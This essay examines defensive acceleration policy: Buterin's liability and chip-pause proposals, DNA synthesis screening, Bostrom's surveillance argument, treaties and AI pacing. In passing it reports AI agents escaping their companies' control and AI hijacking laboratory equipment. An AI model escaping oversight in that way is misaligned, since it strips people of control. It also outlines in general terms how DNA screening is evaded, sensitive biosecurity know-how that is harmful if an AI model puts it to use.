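Nuclear weapons provide some evidence, because no country has had a reliable defense against a large nuclear attack since the 1950s. Both superpowers offered to protect their allies. In 1966 France withdrew its forces from NATO's military command and told American troops to leave, and they left. In 1956 Hungary announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, and Soviet troops overthrew its government within days. Both alliances faced the same nuclear threat, so weak defenses don't explain why the United States accepted its ally's decision and the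 Soviet Union did not. American voters and courts could restrain their government, while Hungarians could only fight an army that was already in their country.

But that protection was unusually easy to provide without watching everyone, because making a nuclear bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium. Few facilities can produce either, so inspectors can concentrate on those. If a small group could make a plague with ordinary laboratory equipment, a protector would have to watch far more people, and something like the freedom tag would be easier to justify. A single weak domain is therefore most likely to lead to permanent rule if the weapon is catastrophic, cheap and easy to hide, which is truer of biology than of the other three domains.

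Strong defenses elsewhere would help to some extent. Secure phones and private messages make mass surveillance harder, and independent electricity and food supplies make it harder to punish a town that refuses to obey. The same defenses would also make it harder for an honest protector to find a hidden laboratory. Clean air and fast vaccines avoid this trade-off because they reduce the harm such a laboratory can do even if nobody finds it.

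## What remains to be done where defense falls short?

Installing clean-air systems and speeding up vaccines will take years, and some weapons may never have a good defense. Governments and companies can still punish carelessness, slow a technology down, limit who gets it, or watch for people who misuse it. All of these measures give somebody power over other people, so they fit awkwardly into a program meant to spread power out. In *d/acc*, Buterin accepted two such measures for a scenario in which AI is very dangerous and superintelligence is only five years away.

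### Making someone pay

Buterin would start with liability, which lets people harmed by an AI sue for damages. He prefers it to detailed rules because those go out of date. SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety measures for models that cost over \$100 million to train. Buterin had defended it against critics who thought it threatened open-source AI, but he came to think it was too closely fitted to the AI of its day. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a very good model for about \$6 million.

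Buterin would hold users liable first, because they decide what the AI does. Users who could be sued would prefer a tool that keeps checking with them to an agent that acts by itself. Suing users also gives companies less reason to spy on their customers or shut out whole regions. Many users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and some are anonymous. But Buterin replies that the average customer is big enough to sue, so developers would still want to sell products that are unlikely to get customers sued.

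He grants that someone richer should be liable too, and suggests the companies that build a model and those that run it as a service. He describes this as a tax on control. People who build things they don't control would be exempt, but those who keep control would have to use some of it for the public's purposes. The rule's weakness is that a company could escape it by publishing a dangerous model's parameters, since it would then no longer control the model.

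His most original proposal is liability for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. Suppose a laboratory could spend \$100,000 a year to cut the yearly chance of a hijack from 1% to 0.1%. A hijack would cost the laboratory \$1 million and everyone else \$1 billion. Without liability, the upgrade would save the laboratory an average of \$9,000 a year, so the laboratory wouldn't buy it. If courts made the laboratory pay 20% of other people's losses, the upgrade would save it about \$1.8 million a year. But a laboratory worth only \$5 million can't lose more than that, so the upgrade would save it at most \$45,000 a year. Liability would therefore change small owners' behavior only if insurance were compulsory, and insurers would then write many of the security rules.

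Liability probably fits defensive acceleration best of the restraints in this section, because courts apply it after the harm and nobody needs permission in advance. But it does nothing to restrain militaries, which Buterin thinks are the likeliest to cause an AI catastrophe. He expects governments to exempt their own militaries from any safety rule.

The US government has moved in the opposite direction. On November 12, 2026, President Trump's AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. An official told Bloomberg that the task force had asked agencies to limit liability for such incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ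 عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. The task force wants regulators to spare companies whose defenses AI has overwhelmed, according to Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*.

A company that expects punishment may hide a break-in, and then nobody else learns from it. CNA notes that AI companies disclosed several escapes by their own agents only weeks or months later. Under a compromise based on Varian's negligence rule, regulators would spare companies from punishment if they met a known standard of care and reported quickly, and leave the others liable. The standard would have to keep rising, since the task force itself argues that protections that were reasonable a short time ago no longer are.

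### A pause button for AI chips

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives three signatures every week, each from a different major international body. At least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would be the same for every device, so the three bodies couldn't let one country's data centers run while stopping another's. Laptops and phones would be exempt. Buterin expects consumers to resist including them because they would hate having to go online for a weekly signature.

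All three bodies have to sign, so any one of them can stop the world's AI. In the table, the bodies decide independently, and each has a 5% chance per year of refusing for a bad reason and a 60% chance of refusing in a real emergency. These numbers are made up.

| Signatures needed to keep running | Chance of a needless stop in a year | Chance of stopping in an emergency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 14% | 94% |
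| Any two | 0.7% | 65% |
| Any one | 0.01% | 22% |

Buterin's choice makes sense if a missed emergency is much worse than a needless stop. But companies would fight a scheme with a one-in-seven chance of a needless stop each year, and a government could threaten one of the bodies to get its way.

If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, a 90% cut would return it to its level about three years earlier, and a 99% cut to its level nearly seven years earlier. AI itself wouldn't go back that far, because developers would keep their trained models. But they could run far fewer copies, which Buterin thinks might determine whether people could stop a runaway AI. Defenders would also have at most a tenth of today's computing power during the pause, including for finding software flaws and designing vaccines in the emergency effort he hopes for.

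He calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. By then there would be no industrial chip to switch off, and the person to sue might be anonymous. He wants the measures to buy time for defenses that last longer.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a similar mechanism for a different purpose. Governments could use it to disable particular chips, such as smuggled ones. The chips would have to renew a license regularly, and could estimate their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometers by timing signals from known landmarks. Many of these functions need only a software update. Buterin objects that export controls assume "we trust our side, but not the other side". Whoever holds the keys to such chips can use them to restrain everyone equally or to keep rivals behind.

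### Limiting who gets the technology

As a general rule, Hendrycks and colleagues would spread a technology widely if it favors defense, and restrict it if it favors attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Their restrictions would cover AI that can design pathogens or attack power grids and water systems. They would guard models from theft, have AI companies verify their customers, and track advanced chips much as governments track enriched uranium. They also want an international ban on publishing the parameters of any AI as skilled as an expert virologist, because nobody can take back a published model.

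Researchers who rely on open models would lose the most capable ones for biology, and AI companies would screen their own staff more closely. The rule is also hard to apply because the same tool can favor defenders in one place and attackers in another. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Chrome gets frequent updates, while software in critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years or decades. An AI that finds software flaws would therefore make Chrome safer but leave a water plant more vulnerable to attack. For such a tool, giving early access only to people who can fix the flaws, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, works better than free release or a ban.

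Buterin told Wiblin that he was open to slowing specific sectors if defenses proved inadequate, and the US government has begun to slow one. In July 2026 it banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which could, for example, make a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), officials will now judge experiments by their possible results instead of relying mainly on a list of pathogens. Buterin suspects that government-funded experiments of this kind may have caused Covid. If he is right, the ban takes power away from the center by stopping a government from funding dangerous research.

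### Checking DNA orders

The most developed restriction is on synthetic DNA, which laboratories order online. After scientists built poliovirus from chemically synthesized pieces in 2002, private companies began looking for ways to prevent misuse (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). A supplier compares each order with known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

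For two decades, checks on DNA orders have been mostly voluntary. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, writes that a company that skips the checks may win the order. He wants the government to regulate his industry.

Researchers have shown how much the checks can miss. In 2024 a group led by Kevin Esvelt of MIT reported that, with the FBI's approval, it had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 had shipped them. No fragment was dangerous by itself. In October 2025 Wittmann and colleagues, in work led by Microsoft, described using AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that they looked unfamiliar but would probably still work. Screening software missed many of them. After an update, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers worked entirely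 on computers, so they don't know how many of the proteins would have been harmful.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes a 2024 US framework that required suppliers to federally funded researchers to check DNA orders in stretches of 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA. On October 13, 2026, suppliers were due to start flagging sequences for what they do as well as what they resemble, but the promised guidance had not appeared, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026). On November 5 the White House replaced the framework.

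NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software by trying to fool it. The software will report suspicious orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. Benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that approved software hasn't authorized. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the researcher's institution.

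Private laboratories and companies aren't covered, and this could defeat the purpose. Suppose 95 of 100 suppliers screen perfectly. An attacker who knows which five don't screen can order from them undetected. If he doesn't know, his first order has a 95% chance of triggering a report, so reporting makes trial and error dangerous. Publishing a list of certified suppliers helps honest buyers, but it also gives an attacker a hint about where else to look.

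*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, quotes biologists who mostly welcome the policy but see other gaps. Esvelt worries that someone could order a dangerous sequence in short pieces from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter pathogens without synthesizing DNA from scratch. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get the funds to do so much work so quickly.

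Congress could extend the screening rules to all gene synthesis providers. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates and DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter asking for this, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Ossoff (2026), a US senator, quoted the letter's warning that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons may "meaningfully erode". A Senate bill, S. 3741, would make the Commerce Department require screening by all providers, and the House has its own bill. Foreign suppliers would remain a problem, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks many would adopt the checks to keep selling to Americans.

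Screening causes honest scientists some delay and loss of privacy, and it requires identity checks, which Buterin dislikes. Cryptography can reduce the loss of privacy. SecureDNA, a free service that Esvelt helped found, screens orders in encrypted form so that it doesn't learn what a customer is making. Hiding the customer's identity is harder, because the FBI can't follow up a report about someone anonymous. Still, screening is a much milder restraint than surveillance because it affects only a small number of purchases.

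### Watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea of differential technology development in 2002, examined the case for surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. If anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from simple materials, he reasons, somebody would have used one, and then others would have too.

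Nick Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, civilization will at some point become extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, nobody can reliably stop governments from harming each other, and people's motives vary widely. Preventing devastation would require extremely effective policing if any small group could make the weapon, and strong global governance if the weapon tempted states to strike first.

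The "freedom tag" that Buterin cites is Bostrom's illustration of how extensive the policing might have to be. Bostrom acknowledges that a tyrant could use the same system.

Such a system would also flag many innocent people. Suppose 100 of the world's 8 billion people are planning an attack, and the system flags 99% of them and 0.01% of everyone else. It would flag 99 plotters and about 800,000 innocent people.

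Buterin's main objection is that the center is often the source of the risk. He criticizes how authorities handled Covid and describes secrecy in biotechnology as a mild, overlooked form of central control. This shows that a global authority would be dangerous, but Bostrom asks whether the alternative would be worse. In the earlier example, 100 groups each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one succeeds within 30 years is about 95%. A global police force that stopped all of them, but had a 1% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, would have a 26% chance of becoming one in that time. If better defenses cut each group's yearly chance to 0.001%, the 30-year risk without the police force would be only 3%. So Buterin is right if defenses can improve that much, and Bostrom's argument is strongest for a weapon against which they can't.

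### Alliances and treaties

The Course Correct argues that people who worry about catastrophic risks put too much effort into defensive technology and too little into political institutions that build alliances, investigate dangers and neutralize threats. In its story of three countries, a wall gives Stateground a chance to use its plague, while an alliance with Countryland would have removed its reason to. The blog calls this emphasis on defense a "cult of the defensive", after the "cult of the offensive", the overconfidence in attack that preceded the First World War.

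It gives no figures for this neglect, but the history of biological weapons supports the claim. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors and only a few permanent staff. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the world's largest biological weapons program. The later treaty on chemical weapons created an inspectorate, which by 2023 had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. This covered only declared stockpiles, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining. Rivals have also cooperated without trusting each other. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure former Soviet uranium and chemical weapons, and Hendrycks and colleagues want similar cooperation with China to keep AI chips from terrorists.

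Treaties do little to restrict ordinary people's freedom, but they leave governments in charge, and small communities can't sign them. Buterin also observes that the world is becoming less cooperative. He therefore wants defenses that work without anyone's agreement, but the decline in cooperation is equally a reason to repair international institutions. Cleaning the air and inspecting treaty compliance require different skills, and both are cheap compared with missile defense.

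### Where the pacing of AI stands

Pacing AI means slowing its development enough for safeguards to keep up. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" took up the idea in July 2026. In September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed about pacing and said OpenAI would match that commitment.

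At the end of September, Trump and the leaders of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord. Shorouk News reports that the accord supports independent auditors and safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended AI behavior. It isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company could meet all of the accord's terms while working as fast as it liked.

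Since then the task force has focused on incident reporting. In October it told developers to report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences, and by November it was offering them incentives instead. Its head, Jay Clayton, said at the November 12 meeting that he was working with the signatories on common standards and that more companies might join. Testing models before release is still voluntary.

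Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary pauses can last, because armies want the same abilities that would trigger a pause, and no country could check whether its rivals had stopped. Buterin agrees that whoever cheats gets ahead. Amodei's evaluators would help check the companies that admit them, but they wouldn't see a secret military project or a foreign company that refused them. Buterin's weekly signatures could enforce a slowdown on everyone at once, but manufacturers would first have to build the mechanism into their chips, and rival governments would have to agree on who signs.
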